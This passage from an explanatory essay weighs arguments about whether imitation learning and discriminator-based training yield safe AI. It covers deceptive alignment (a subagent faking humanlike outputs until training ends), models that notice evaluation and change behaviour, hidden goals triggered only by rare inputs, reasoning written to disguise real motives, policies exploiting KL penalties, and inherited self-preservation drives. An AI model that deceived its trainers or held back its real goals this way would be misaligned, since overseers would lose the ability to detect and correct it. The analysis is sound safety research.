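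Krueger answered that he didn't expect anyone to have an idealised discriminator in time. He was concerned with the systems people would build over the coming decades. Later experiments partly support both of them. Damani and colleagues' discriminator didn't learn to reward working programs, while Bou and colleagues' larger discriminators could reward correct arithmetic. None of these experiments tested whether a discriminator can recognise an attempt to gain control.

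### Imitating people until training ends

A model could also imitate people as a means to another goal. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in their 2019 paper on learned optimisation. Suppose training produces a model with a *subagent*, a part that chooses outputs to serve its own goal. If the subagent can work out that training would change it for producing inhuman outputs, its best strategy is to produce humanlike ones until training ends. On the training data, this model imitates people as well as an honest one does.

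Cohen and Hutter object that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning agents, and so give little support to a claim about imitators. They report that Hubinger considers the problem general. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also explains that any flexible training by gradient descent, including next-word prediction, can produce a model that pursues its own objective. The objection doesn't apply to a policy trained against a discriminator, because that policy does learn by reinforcement.

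They also question whether the subagent would have the beliefs that deception requires. It would have to represent itself as running on a computer on Earth, with outputs that affect its parameters now and the world later. An imitator doesn't need these beliefs, because its predictions have never had a visible effect outside the computation and nothing after the next update affects their accuracy.

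A policy that acts observes the effects of its actions, at least within an episode. Policies that start as language models have also learned from text about how AI training works. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. This makes the beliefs needed for deception less far-fetched, but it doesn't show that pure imitators would become deceptive.

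Cohen and Hutter's other reply is that training should gradually put a deceptive subagent's parameters to better use. A deceptive model needs a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the subagent only has to approve that part's output, which a constant "yes" would do just as well. The subagent can't prevent its parameters from being changed, because approving the output is its only acceptable choice and gives it no control over the many small changes in each gradient update. Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on the model's architecture.

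A discriminator reward may provide less of this pressure. Once the policy matches people, a perfect discriminator scores every attempt the same, so under Bou and colleagues' algorithm the reward no longer changes any parameters and a useless subagent could remain. Supervised training, by contrast, keeps adjusting parameters on individual examples because people's exact answers remain unpredictable. Real discriminators make errors that also keep changing the parameters, but nothing directs those changes against the subagent specifically.

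### Agents inside the predictor

Paul Christiano's 2016 objection concerns an ideal predictor that considers many explanations of its data and favours simple ones. Some explanations might describe another universe, where intelligent beings suspect that such a predictor is simulating them. The beings could make this explanation credible by broadcasting data that matches the human record so far. They could then insert a well-timed "mistake" that served their interests, for example by leading people to build an AI that works for the beings. A predictor that gave this explanation enough weight would output the mistake.

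Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation leaves out the beings. In Christiano's account, the beings choose what to broadcast by sampling from worlds that are important and exploitable, but a predictor could sample from the same worlds directly. Both explanations must also specify where in our world the data comes from, so including the beings gives no advantage there. If including them adds 30 bits to the description, a simplicity prior gives that explanation about a billionth of the weight of the simpler one.

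Christiano claims only that his argument may apply to the advanced systems people end up building. The dispute over which explanation is simpler is unsettled and rests entirely on theory. If the objection is right, it could affect both the policy and the discriminator in adversarial training, since the policy usually starts as a pretrained predictor and the discriminator predicts where outputs came from.

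Cohen and Hutter also answer three shorter objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and the part that decides may seek power to improve its accuracy (Yudkowsky, 2008) | That part has only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to model its effects on the outside world |
| A model that can simulate human planning contains the ability to plan (Yudkowsky, 2023) | Working out a plan inside a computation doesn't carry it out |
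| A model may come to believe that it is writing the story of an AI that takes over (Branwen, 2022) | A human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would really work |

The replies to Yudkowsky are weaker for an agent with an email account, because its outputs affect the world. But if it imitates people well, the plans it carries out should still be the kind people make.

### What the discriminator never receives

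All these objections concern processes inside the model, and several recent methods even hide the model's written reasoning from the discriminator. The demonstrations contain no reasoning, so the discriminator could otherwise identify the policy's outputs just by the presence of reasoning. Damani and colleagues remove the reasoning, and Cai and colleagues give their critic only the question and the two answers. Bou and colleagues also exclude badly formatted outputs from the discriminator's training, so that reasoning can't leak into its input.

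The reward still affects the hidden reasoning, because Bou and colleagues update the policy on its whole output, including the reasoning. A high score strengthens whatever reasoning led to the answer. In one attempt, the model might look for the bug, and in another it might consider which patch would pass for a person's. If both attempts produce the same patch, they get the same reward.

Some methods score reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues learn a reward from experts' reasoning, and *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a discriminator to distinguish short slices of the policy's reasoning from reference slices. Scoring reasoning could expose reasoning about how to deceive. But written reasoning is also an output, and a policy may learn to write acceptable reasoning that has little to do with how it reaches its answer. Leaving reasoning unscored at least avoids direct pressure to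 disguise it, so developers can inspect it for signs of other goals.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure inconsistency between a model's reasoning and an apparently safe final answer. The inconsistency increased when an attacker supplied the beginning of the model's response. A discriminator given only the final answers could not detect it.

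A discriminator also judges only the situations that come up in training. Two policies that behave identically on every training prompt earn the same reward, even if they behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a policy does something dangerous in one situation in a million. A set of 22,000 random prompts has about a 98% chance of containing no such situation. If people use the model a million times a day, such a situation will come up about once a day.

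In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, one character compares a language model to an actress who plays a drunk while sober, and to a con man who returns a borrowed $5 in order to borrow more later. The other replies that a mismatch between the role and the real goal must show up in behaviour under some conditions, and that training often produces the intended behaviour on new inputs too. Both can be right, because a discriminator can correct a mismatch only if training includes the conditions that reveal it. A model like the con man would wait to act on its real goal until it met conditions that training didn't include.

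Researchers could test whether passing as human shows that a model has human goals. They could plant a goal that affects the model's behaviour only after a rare phrase, then train the model against a discriminator on prompts without the phrase. If the planted behaviour survived, passing as human in training would be poor evidence of the model's goals. A planted goal would differ from one that arose in training, so the test could not show how often training creates such goals.

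### Staying close to an imitator

Imitation may be safe by itself, but developers often optimise an imitator further. To limit the changes, they penalise the policy's KL divergence from the original model, as both Damani and colleagues and Bou and colleagues do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty may not restrain a capable optimiser.

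The original model only approximates people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the model exactly, including that 1%, has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from people.

The problem is greatest in new situations. A careful Bayesian imitator that has never seen how people respond to some event can't rule out many possible responses, and it gives more weight to simple ones, such as "maximise the reward from now on". Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a limit. That limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward, the event and one other number, and not directly on the amount of human data. More data leaves fewer simple events unseen,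 but the benefit grows extremely slowly.

An experiment tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a policy based on the same model played a teacher. The policy received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The experiment limited the policy's total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward model gave the empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Switching to silence used much of the budget at the start, but staying silent used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the policy also moved toward silence, but with less success. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons.

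A budget of 10 nats lets a model adopt a behaviour that the original model would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. The experiment supports their claim that an optimiser can exploit simple behaviours that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't confirm that the policies with the highest rewards are generally simple, and the silence it produced is far from catastrophic.

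A discriminator that keeps training should handle this case better than the KL penalty, because it compares the policy with the human data rather than with an imperfect model of that data. If one human teacher in 22,000 stayed silent and the policy did so in 90% of conversations, a perfect discriminator would give silence a score of about 0.00005. But the discriminator would have no human data for an unprecedented event either.

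Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, their equal average is 2.3%, but the pessimistic imitator uses 0%. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator must then avoid that action. The imitator asks a person for help when the models' probabilities differ too much for it to settle on an action. The guarantee holds only if at least one of the models considered is accurate, and nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when Cohen and colleagues wrote the paper.

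Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, argue that training a model to imitate human text may pass on human drives such as self-preservation, which could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. They propose a predictor that treats a sentence such as "I don't want to die" as evidence about whoever wrote it, not as an attitude to copy.

Training for this predictor must depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, and must never reward the effects of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training that meets these conditions is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that such predictors are rare to begin with and several other assumptions hold. They specify requirements for the system but not a complete algorithm. Discriminator training does not meet those requirements because each update depends on the policy's own outputs.
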